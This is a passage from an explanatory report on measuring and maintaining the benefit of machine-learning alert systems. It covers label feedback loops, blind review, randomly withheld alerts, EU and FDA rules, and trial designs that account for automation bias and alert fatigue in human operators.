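A model that looks best after one update may be worse after five. To test this, the team needs past cases with clean labels, such as those from a silent deployment. It divides some of these into batches the size of a normal update and runs the model on the first batch. It then changes the labels as operators would, using the confirmation rates from the audit, and retrains the model. After repeating this for each batch, it tests the final model on clean cases it set aside. A second run that assumes operators accept every alert gives a worst case.

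The team can use the same simulation to choose a threshold. Organisations often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On the intensive-care records, this choice gave a false positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues propose that experts first set the lowest acceptable performance. The team then simulates updates for each threshold that meets this standard and picks the one with the best average result. If there are too few cases for a simulation, the team picks the acceptable threshold with the lowest false positive rate.

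They tested this last rule using a threshold with a false positive rate of 9%. F1 was lower at first, but it ended up higher than with the usual method for the larger of two neural networks. AUC was also better on average for both networks after the first few years. But a higher threshold misses more real events from the start, so the experts' minimum should include recall.

Simulations can also show whether a complex model is worth the risk. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, can reduce that risk. Adam and colleagues tried two forms on their largest network: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both substantially reduced the deterioration and improved the first model, so there is little reason not to use them.

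### Comparing the new model with the frozen one

Silent deployment before launch cannot reveal the feedback loop, even if the team repeatedly retrains the model on data from that period, because the model has not influenced the labels. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, similarly conclude that a silent trial can measure diagnostic performance and technical reliability but not how the output affects clinical decisions.

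When a new model runs silently alongside a live one, the live model's alerts still influence the labels. Suppose the new model flags 30 of the 60 events that the live model misses. No operator reviews them, so the database stores them as negatives, and the new model seems to have raised 30 extra false alarms. The comparison therefore favours whichever candidate most resembles the live model.

Blind review of the cases on which the models disagree avoids this. Suppose each model flags 630 cases in a month, and 500 of those are flagged by both. Any difference in how many real events they find must come from the other 260 cases, 130 from each model. Reviewing all 260 takes about 43 hours. If 30 of the new model's 130 are real, against 18 of the old model's, the new model finds 12 more events with the same number of alerts. That could still be luck, since two equally good models would differ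 by at least that much about one month in nine.

The disagreements also show whom an update helps or harms. Bilionis and colleagues found that up to 7% of predictions changed from one retraining to the next. These changes were more common for girls, older children and children from poorer or less educated households, and did not always show up in overall accuracy. In an alert system, the team should check whether the new model has stopped flagging any type of event.

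The team can use the audit sample for the other checks, such as whether predicted risks match the weighted event rates. It must not train the model on cases it will use for the comparison. It can test on each audit sample first, then add it to the training data for a later update.

The team should write the release rule before it sees the results. The rule might require the new model to find at least as many real events as the frozen model with the same number of alerts, keep every important alert type, and maintain its performance through the simulated updates. If the new model fails, the organisation can keep the frozen one and adjust its threshold or recalibrate its scores on the audit sample. If the new model passes, the organisation should still keep the frozen one available as a replacement for the first few months.

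### Withholding some alerts at random

None of these methods recovers what would have happened to a flagged case if nobody had received the alert. An organisation can find out by withholding a small random share of alerts and recording the outcomes.

Suppose the team withholds 5% of alerts in the worked example, or about 32 a month, of which seven are real. Because the choice is random, these cases resemble the other alerts except that operators did not see them. Their outcomes therefore give the event rate among flagged cases without the alert's influence. For retraining, the team can drop the alerts that operators saw and give each withheld one a weight of 20. This keeps high-scoring cases represented in the training data, whereas dropping every flagged case would remove them.

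After a year, the organisation would have withheld 378 alerts and could estimate precision to within about four percentage points. But if operators would have confirmed 90% of the real alerts and prevented half of the events they confirmed, withholding the alerts would allow about three more events a month, or 38 a year. Blind review can measure precision without allowing these extra events when the event leaves evidence. Withholding makes sense only when acting on an alert changes the outcome and the organisation has no other way to learn the true risk.

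Withholding alerts also works only if someone records outcomes whether or not there was an alert. If the labels come from operators' verdicts, a withheld alert produces no label. Staff may also treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have done when the software hid its predictions. Patients whose alerts were withheld could then do worse than they would have in a hospital with no model.

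The ethical objection is that the organisation knowingly withholds a warning that might have helped someone. The patients who bear this risk are also not the ones who will benefit from a better model later. Adam and colleagues (2020) raise a practical objection to other researchers' suggestion of adding some randomness to automated decisions. They argue that clinicians would stop trusting a model that treated two similar patients differently, so hospitals would not accept it. They offer this as a judgement and did not survey clinicians.

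One reply is that if nobody knows whether the alerts help, withholding some of them is no worse for patients than introducing the system ward by ward. This argument weakens as evidence of benefit builds up, and fails for alerts that staff already know save lives.

Busy organisations already withhold some alerts in effect, by leaving them unread. The overloaded team leaves 210 unread a month, and if it chose 32 of those at random in advance, it would learn something from cases it was going to neglect anyway. This would be hard to defend as a permanent arrangement, though, because the money for the study might be better spent on more staff.

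The organisation can also reduce the harm by withholding only the alerts closest to the threshold. If one in ten of these is real, withholding 32 would allow about 1.4 extra events a month instead of three. A slightly higher threshold would have excluded these alerts anyway, and would have been a reasonable choice. The results would not apply to higher scores, where deference may be strongest. A separate reviewer could also read each withheld alert within a fixed time and release the urgent ones, but each release removes a case from the clean data, so the remaining cases are no longer a random sample.

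To protect trust, the organisation could leave the score in the case file and randomise only whether it sends an alert. It should also tell staff that it withholds some alerts, which might remind them that a case without an alert isn't necessarily safe. Staff who look up the score will contaminate some of the labels, but the organisation can check the log to see who did.

The harm that withholding an alert can cause depends on the field. A bank can refund a customer whose fraud alert it withheld, but a security team might never recover from one ignored intrusion, so it should probably withhold only minor alerts. In medicine, an independent ethics committee should decide whether alerts can be withheld.

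### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions both automation bias and feedback loops in its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. These people must also be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system.

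Knowing about automation bias may not reduce it much, judging by how little Skitka's students benefited from instructions to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, a hospital that gives nurses too many alerts to check can undo the effect of the provider's warnings.

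The European Commission's *Article 15* page, whose wording predates the changes of July 2026, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Under that wording, developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

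It is unclear how this applies to a model that a company retrains every few months and releases as a new version. The company could argue that each version is fixed and so doesn't "continue to learn". It could also point out that the rule refers to future inputs, whereas operators' verdicts enter the loop as labels. A regulator could reasonably reply that the rule is meant to prevent contaminated training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with Article 15 more generally. Article 15 requires no particular method, so an organisation that audits its labels and simulates its updates would at least have evidence to show.

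Neither article binds high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

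The Act generally applies to high-risk systems in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Organisations that retrain regularly therefore need to know whether an update counts as a significant change.

### What the US regulator allows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A significant change to a device can require a new application, but a manufacturer can avoid this for planned updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

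The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

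The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, and a plan that allows retraining doesn't guarantee clean labels. But a manufacturer could write the safeguards into its plan by specifying where the update labels will come from, how many cases blind reviewers will check, and what result would stop a release. Few manufacturers seem to have much experience with this so far. Bilionis and colleagues cite research that found few approved AI devices report any retraining after release.

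## Measuring benefit when operators' behaviour changes

An organisation can retrain a model on clean labels, test it properly and still get no benefit from it. An alert prevents harm only if an operator reads it, believes it and acts on it, and the action works:

harms prevented = true alerts × share read × share of those acted on × share where acting prevents harm

Suppose acting on a true alert in the main worked example prevents harm in one case in three. Operators who read all 140 true alerts and act on 90% of them prevent 42 harms a month. The overloaded team, which leaves a third of its alerts unread, prevents 28 with the same model. If a new model raised recall from 70% to 80% without sending more alerts, that team would prevent about four more harms a month. Keeping the current model and adding enough staff to clear the backlog would instead prevent 14 more.

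| | Every alert read | A third unread |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 126 | 84 |
| False alerts acted on | 147 | 98 |
| Harms prevented | 42 | 28 |
| Harms prevented, if every confirmed alert counts | 91 | 61 |

Crediting the model with every confirmed alert would give the figures in the last row, which are more than twice the true ones. Wrong confirmations inflate these figures just as they inflate apparent precision, so the model seems more useful as operators defer to it more.

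Acting on a false alert also does damage, such as an unnecessary course of antibiotics or a blocked card. If each needless action does a tenth as much damage as one harm, the 147 needless actions cancel out about 15 of the 42 prevented harms. If each does 29% as much damage, they cancel out all 42. The organisation should also subtract the cost of the 105 hours of review.

The figure of one in three must measure the difference the alert makes, because operators find some events without help. In the survey of CHARTwatch alerts, clinicians had already expected 36 of the 100 patients to deteriorate. If operators in the example would have acted just as early without the alert in a third of the 126 true-alert cases, the system prevents 28 harms instead of 42.

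The Epic sepsis model illustrates both problems. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 53% when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Many of its correct predictions therefore came after a clinician had begun to investigate. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. If operators in the worked example read the same share of alerts, they would prevent five or six harms a month.

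*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems outside medicine. In a large pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested a programme for each jobseeker. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Liu and colleagues also stress that an organisation without a model would still set priorities somehow, perhaps with a simple written rule. A fair evaluation compares the model with the method the organisation would otherwise use.

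### Sepsis alerts confirmed within three hours

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins. Its best-known evaluation covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than the others. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, gives the adjusted difference in mortality as 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it saved one life for about every 30 patients who received it.

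In this study, which the commentary on medical AI calls a trial, nobody assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, and this could skew the results. For example, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, an alert may wait more than three hours because the care team is small or overwhelmed, and such a team may also give worse care in other ways.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive when the ward is well staffed and 1,000 when it is stretched, and prompt confirmation makes no difference to anyone's survival:

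| | Well staffed | Stretched | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 800 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Not confirmed promptly | 200 | 700 | 900 |
| Death rate, prompt | 14% | 20% | 15.6% |
| Death rate, not prompt | 14% | 20% | 18.7% |

The gap in the last column is three percentage points, close to the TREWS result. The researchers adjusted for as many differences between patients as they could, which should remove some of this kind of bias, but adjustment works only for recorded factors. An alert log can help because it shows how many alerts were waiting when each new one arrived, which is a rough measure of how busy the team was.

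Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study estimates the benefit of responding promptly in hospitals that already use TREWS. Even with perfect adjustment, it could not be used to estimate the benefit of TREWS itself, which is the main question. For that, researchers would need similar patients whose clinicians received no alerts.

Few studies of sepsis alerts measure patient outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, and only three measured what happened to patients in practice. One, a randomised trial in Thailand, found that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. This is good evidence that the alerts changed what staff did, but it does not show how many lives would be saved by treating eight percentage points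 more patients within the hour.

### Deaths after CHARTwatch

The CHARTwatch evaluation had a comparison group without alerts. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), the hospital network's own announcement, reports a 26% reduction in the risk of unexpected death on the general medicine ward. Notebookcheck gives the underlying rates as 2.1% before the system and 1.6% after.

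CHARTwatch went live during the pandemic, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix its effect with the effects of everything else that changed at the hospital. The researchers also examined other medical wards that had no alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, lists 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 comparison admissions. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison wards from the change on the ward with alerts. For example, if deaths on the other wards had fallen by 0.2 points over the same period, the alerts could account for only 0.3 of the 0.5 points.

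This removes the effect of anything that changed all the wards equally, but not the effect of changes specific to general medicine, such as new staff or a different mix of patients. The alerts also came with a care pathway for high-risk patients, and nurses used the risk information to decide whom to monitor and how to share out patients. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the model, the pathway and these staffing decisions, and a hospital that installed only the model might see a smaller benefit.

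The sample is also small for an outcome this rare. If half of the general medicine admissions came before the launch and half after, the fall amounts to about 34 deaths, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 65 after allowing for chance. Subtracting the change on the comparison wards adds uncertainty. If the death rate there was similar, the margin of error would be about 0.75 percentage points, which is larger than the fall itself. The result is promising, but the 26% is easy to overinterpret.

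The SGEM (2024), which appraises medical studies, notes that the evaluation excluded palliative patients. That makes sense for a system meant to prevent unexpected deaths, but it can make the system look more beneficial than it is if patients are classified after the alert. If an alert leads a doctor to recognise that a patient is dying and arrange palliative care, that death would then be excluded even though the alert saved no one. An evaluation can avoid this by classifying patients before the first alert, or by also counting all deaths.

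A randomised trial of a different warning system provides stronger evidence that such systems can save lives. Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, randomised whole hospital units. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of this kind with 74 units and about 60,000 admissions, in which 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in those without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The system used nurses' notes, so its benefit may depend on how thoroughly nurses write them.

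Trials have to be this large because alerts affect few of the people in them. Suppose every real event in the worked example causes harm unless an operator prevents it. The harm rate is then 2% without alerts and 1.58% when operators read every alert. A trial would need about 16,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With the overloaded team, the rate falls only to 1.72%, and the trial would need about 37,000 cases in each group. Both trials would need more cases if cases on the same ward resemble each other. An organisation that runs a trial with an overloaded team may therefore conclude that its model is useless, when the result is mostly due to unread alerts.

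### Truck repairs with and without a prediction

Benefit is easier to measure in maintenance, where most costs are financial. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied about 700 heavy trucks at an American consumer goods company. Before March 2020, technicians used each truck's data, about 4,000 sensor readings and ten fault codes a day, to judge which engines needed repair. The company then bought a tool that turned the same data into alerts.

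High-severity alerts came before 21% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of weeks without a breakdown. By those figures, roughly one high-severity alert in seven preceded a breakdown, though repairs will have prevented breakdowns after some of the others. Technicians repaired the engine in the same week after 36.6% of high-severity alerts. They already tended to repair trucks in that condition before they had the tool, and Harris and Yellen estimate that the alerts raised the chance of a repair by 18 percentage points.

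Yet the raw records show no significant change in how often trucks were repaired or broke down. The tool may still have had an effect, since the average cost of a repair had risen by about a fifth and the workshops had become busier, probably because of the pandemic. Both changes give technicians a reason to put off repairs.

To separate the tool's effect from these changes, Harris and Yellen built a model of the technicians' choices. In its simplest form, a technician repairs the engine when

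believed chance of a breakdown > cost of a repair / cost of a breakdown

The full model also accounts for the effect of a repair on later weeks. The researchers used it to estimate, from the repairs technicians chose, how likely the technicians thought breakdowns were. These beliefs predicted breakdowns with an AUC of 0.60 before the tool and 0.70 with it. The best prediction the researchers could make from the data reached 0.78.

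They then simulated technicians with and without the tool at the old repair costs. The tool saved $240 to $480 per truck per year, 85% of the most that better decisions could have saved. The range reflects two assumed costs of a breakdown, $5,000 and $10,000. For 700 trucks, the saving is $168,000 to $336,000 a year, before subtracting the price of the tool.

Almost all of the saving came from avoiding unnecessary repairs, and the number of breakdowns did not fall. The managers had bought the tool to warn technicians of trouble, but it was more useful for showing them when an engine was probably fine. The earlier experiments showed that relying on the absence of an alert leads to errors of omission, but here it seems to have helped on average. Technicians also did well while ignoring most of the alerts, partly because some repairs were too expensive to be worth doing. This would look like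 alert fatigue to anyone who measured only the response rate.

These savings come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. It assumes that technicians know nothing about the risk of a breakdown beyond what the truck's data contain, although a technician who has talked to the driver or heard a strange noise knows more. It also assumes that a repair always prevents the breakdown. The study had no comparison over the same period with a similar fleet that didn't use the tool. However, the researchers found no sign that the supplier had retrained the tool during the study, so its alerts meant the same thing throughout.

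### When earlier alerts affect later decisions

A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions. The easiest kind to run randomises individual cases. A computer randomly assigns each case to be shown to the operator with or without the model's output. With enough cases, the two groups should be alike in everything else.

The difficulty is that the same operator handles both groups. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine what happens when an operator's response to one case depends on what the model showed in earlier cases. They write about judges who see risk scores for defendants, but their reasoning applies to any operator. They define responsiveness as the chance that an operator follows a recommendation they would otherwise have gone against, and describe three ways it might change:

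- **Exposure:** responsiveness rises with the share of past cases in which the operator saw the model's output. People like to work consistently, so they may ignore a tool that is available only some of the time.
- **Capacity:** responsiveness falls as the operator sees more high-risk predictions, because there is only so much time or money for acting on them.
- **Low trust:** responsiveness falls as the operator sees more predictions that turn out to be wrong. Raji and Liu identify this with alert fatigue.

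In a trial that randomises cases, each operator sees the model's output for perhaps half of them. The trial then measures how operators respond to a system that is available for only some cases, while the organisation wants to know how they would respond if it were always on.

The first example uses the exposure model. Suppose operators who always followed the model would escalate 20 percentage points more cases than they do unaided. Their responsiveness starts at 30% and rises to 70% if they see the output every time. Full use would raise the escalation rate by 14 points (70% of 20). In the trial, responsiveness reaches only 50%, so the measured effect is 10 points.

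Limited capacity has the opposite effect. Suppose responsiveness starts at 50% and falls by 0.4 percentage points for every 1% of past cases in which the operator saw a high-risk prediction. If the model rates half of all cases as high-risk, responsiveness falls to 30% with the system always on, but only to 40% in the trial. The true effect is 6 percentage points, but the trial estimate is 8. By the same reasoning, a trial under the low-trust model would overstate the effect, because operators in the trial see only half of the model's mistakes.

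The assumption that fails here is non-interference, which means that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on whether the operator had help with another. Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem, because a trial with ten times as many would still measure the response to a system that is available for only half of them, just more precisely.

Interference is also hard to test for afterwards. Raji and Liu discuss an experiment in Wisconsin in which one judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. The original researchers found no significant sign that earlier cases had affected later ones. But their test reshuffled the order of the cases while keeping the share with a score at one half. A judge who had formed a habit suited to seeing scores in half the cases would behave the same way in any order, so the test could miss this effect.

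Raji and Liu used data from that experiment to simulate several judges with different shares of assisted cases. The choice of shares changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. Lowering the threshold for a high-risk prediction also reduced the measured effect when capacity was limited. The simulated judges followed the three models by design, so these results show how misleading a trial could be if people behave this way, but are not evidence that judges do.

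The remedy is to randomise operators, so that some always have the system and others never do. Each operator then has a consistent experience, and the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the effect of full use.

### Four effects of repeated alerts

An overall difference between the groups still doesn't explain how operators' behaviour changed. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define four effects that together describe it. Here are some invented results from the sixth month of a trial:

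| Operators | Correct decisions in month 6 |
|---|---|
| Never had alerts | 70% |
| Received alerts for the first time this month | 80% |
| Received alerts every month | 76% |
| Received alerts until last month, but not now | 66% |

The global effect, which most trials are designed to measure, compares operators who have always had alerts with those who never have. Here it is +6 percentage points. The immediate effect compares operators seeing alerts for the first time with those who have never had them, and is +10 points. The habituation effect compares long-standing users with first-time users, and is −4 points. The global effect is always the sum of the other two.

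The skilling effect is the difference in performance between operators who have just lost their alerts and those who never had any. Here it is also −4 points, which suggests that operators have become worse at finding events unaided. An organisation will want to know this before its alert system first fails.

The signs of the effects, taken together, can suggest what to fix. If the immediate effect is negative but habituation is positive, operators need time to learn the system, and practising on old cases before they start might prevent some of the early harm to real ones. In the example, the alerts help at first and then lose part of their value. Operators may have started to ignore correct alerts or to accept wrong ones. The four effects don't show which happened, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing operators. The wrong-confirmation rate and the share of true alerts dismissed would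 show this more directly.

The effects also help to explain changes over time. For example, the immediate effect might have risen from +8 points in the first month to +10 now, perhaps because new kinds of cases suit the model better. If habituation has reduced the benefit by 4 points over the same period, the global effect has fallen from +8 to +6. A manager who sees only the global effect might blame the whole drop on fatigue and miss the rise in the immediate effect.

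Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge trial to measure all four effects. Some operators always have alerts, some never do, and the rest either gain or lose them at different times. A five-month trial needs at least ten operators to fill every pattern: one who always has alerts, one who never does, four who gain them and four who lose them. In month three, for example, the immediate effect is measured by comparing operators who have just gained alerts with everyone who has never had them, including those due to gain them later.

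Most researchers have not looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published from 2023 to mid-2026. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the assistance ended, although some people in every trial used the algorithm more than once. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios. The median trial asked each person for 28 decisions, which is far too few to detect fatigue that builds up over months. An AI tool searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, which one of the researchers checked, so the counts may be slightly off.

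### How wrong a trial can be

Wang and Baiocchi also calculate the error in a trial that randomises cases. Here p is the share of cases with assistance, μ is the chance that the algorithm is right, and β is the carryover, or how strongly past exposure changes an operator's chance of agreeing with the algorithm. After many cases, the measured effect on correct decisions differs from the true global effect by the amounts below. The examples assume that half the cases have assistance and the algorithm is right 80% of the time.

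| How operators change | Long-run error | Carryover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree more with every use | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | 0.2 | −6 points |
| They agree less after wrong recommendations | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | −0.2 | +1.2 points |
| They learn when to agree | −(1 − p)β | 0.2 | −10 points |

The first row describes growing automation bias, which makes a trial too pessimistic here because the algorithm is right four times out of five. Operators who agree with it more often therefore make more correct decisions. Each extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.8 points of correct decisions and removes 0.2, a net gain of 0.6. If operators always have assistance, habit raises their agreement by 20 points and their accuracy by 12. In the trial they have it half of the time, so they gain only 6 points, and the trial underestimates the benefit by the other 6.

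Alert fatigue, in the second row, works in the opposite direction. Only wrong recommendations reduce agreement, and one in five is wrong, so full use lowers agreement by 4 points and accuracy by 2.4. Operators in the trial see half as many wrong recommendations and lose 1.2 points of accuracy, so the trial overstates the benefit by 1.2 points.

In the third row, operators agree more when the algorithm is right and less when it is wrong. Both changes help, so a trial that gives them half the practice misses a larger benefit.

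The error in the third row doesn't depend on how often the algorithm is right, but the signs in the first two rows hold only if it is right more than half the time. In the main worked example, only 22% of alerts are real. If a trial covered only the alert queue, growing agreement with the algorithm would mostly mean confirming more false alerts, and by the first formula the trial would overstate the benefit by 5.6 points. Fatigue would make operators reject more alerts, most of them false, and the trial would understate the benefit by about 4.4 points. These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an event is ten times as harmful as a needless response, confirming more alerts is worthwhile even at 22% precision, and the errors in measured benefit change sign again. An organisation should therefore decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it tries to predict whether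 its trial will overstate or understate the benefit.

The errors are smaller in short trials because habits take time to form. Suppose each new case counts for a tenth of an operator's accumulated exposure. With 28 decisions per operator, the error in the average effect in the first example is 4 points instead of 6, and it gets closer to 6 in a longer trial.

The double wedge design avoids this bias but needs many more operators, because those who have gained or lost alerts no longer count towards the global effect and decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Wang and Baiocchi simulated the total error, from bias and chance together, in estimates of the average global effect. With growing agreement and a carryover of 0.2, their design had a lower total error than randomising cases once a trial had about 175 operators. This threshold rose to about 833 operators with a carryover of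 0.1, and about 3,678 with 0.05. For fatigue with a carryover of −0.2, it was about 5,827. The median trial in their review had 89 people.

For many organisations, then, the double wedge takes too many resources if they only want to know whether the system helps overall. Assigning operators to get alerts either always or never also avoids the bias, and it uses every operator for that one comparison. The double wedge is worth running when a large organisation has reason to expect fatigue or deference and wants to measure it. The team in the worked example has 70 hours a month for reviews, less than one full-time job, so it would have to join a trial with other organisations to use it.

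All of these designs assume that operators don't influence each other. But a nurse who has stopped trusting the alerts may tell colleagues. Patients moved to intensive care because of an alert also take beds that other patients might have needed. In such cases, a trial can randomise whole wards or sites, as Rossetti and colleagues did, but it then needs many sites.

### Retraining during the trial

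Wang and Baiocchi's calculations also require the algorithm to stay fixed for the whole trial. If the organisation retrains it in month three, operators who first receive alerts in month four respond to a different model from the one their colleagues started with. It is then hard to tell whether a fall in correct decisions comes from habituation or from a worse model.

When the model is retrained on operator labels, one group's deference could also affect another group's results, because the verdicts of operators who have had alerts since the first month would shape the model that later starters receive. Randomising operators doesn't prevent this if they all share one model.

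The simplest solution is to freeze the model until the trial ends, but the trial then measures only that version's benefit, which may not survive several rounds of retraining. To include the feedback loop in the measured effect, an organisation could randomly assign sites to work with or without alerts, and give each site with alerts its own copy of the model, retrained only on that site's labels. Few organisations have enough sites for this, and the trial would have to run through several updates.

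A trial with a frozen model can still help with later retraining. Wang and Baiocchi's design runs the algorithm silently on unassisted cases and records what it would have recommended. When operators who have never had alerts handle these cases, the model doesn't influence their judgements or actions. Their verdicts and the outcomes can go into the next training set, much like the randomly withheld alerts in the previous section. The organisation should keep these records separate from those of operators who have just lost their alerts, because the system may already have changed how those operators judge cases.
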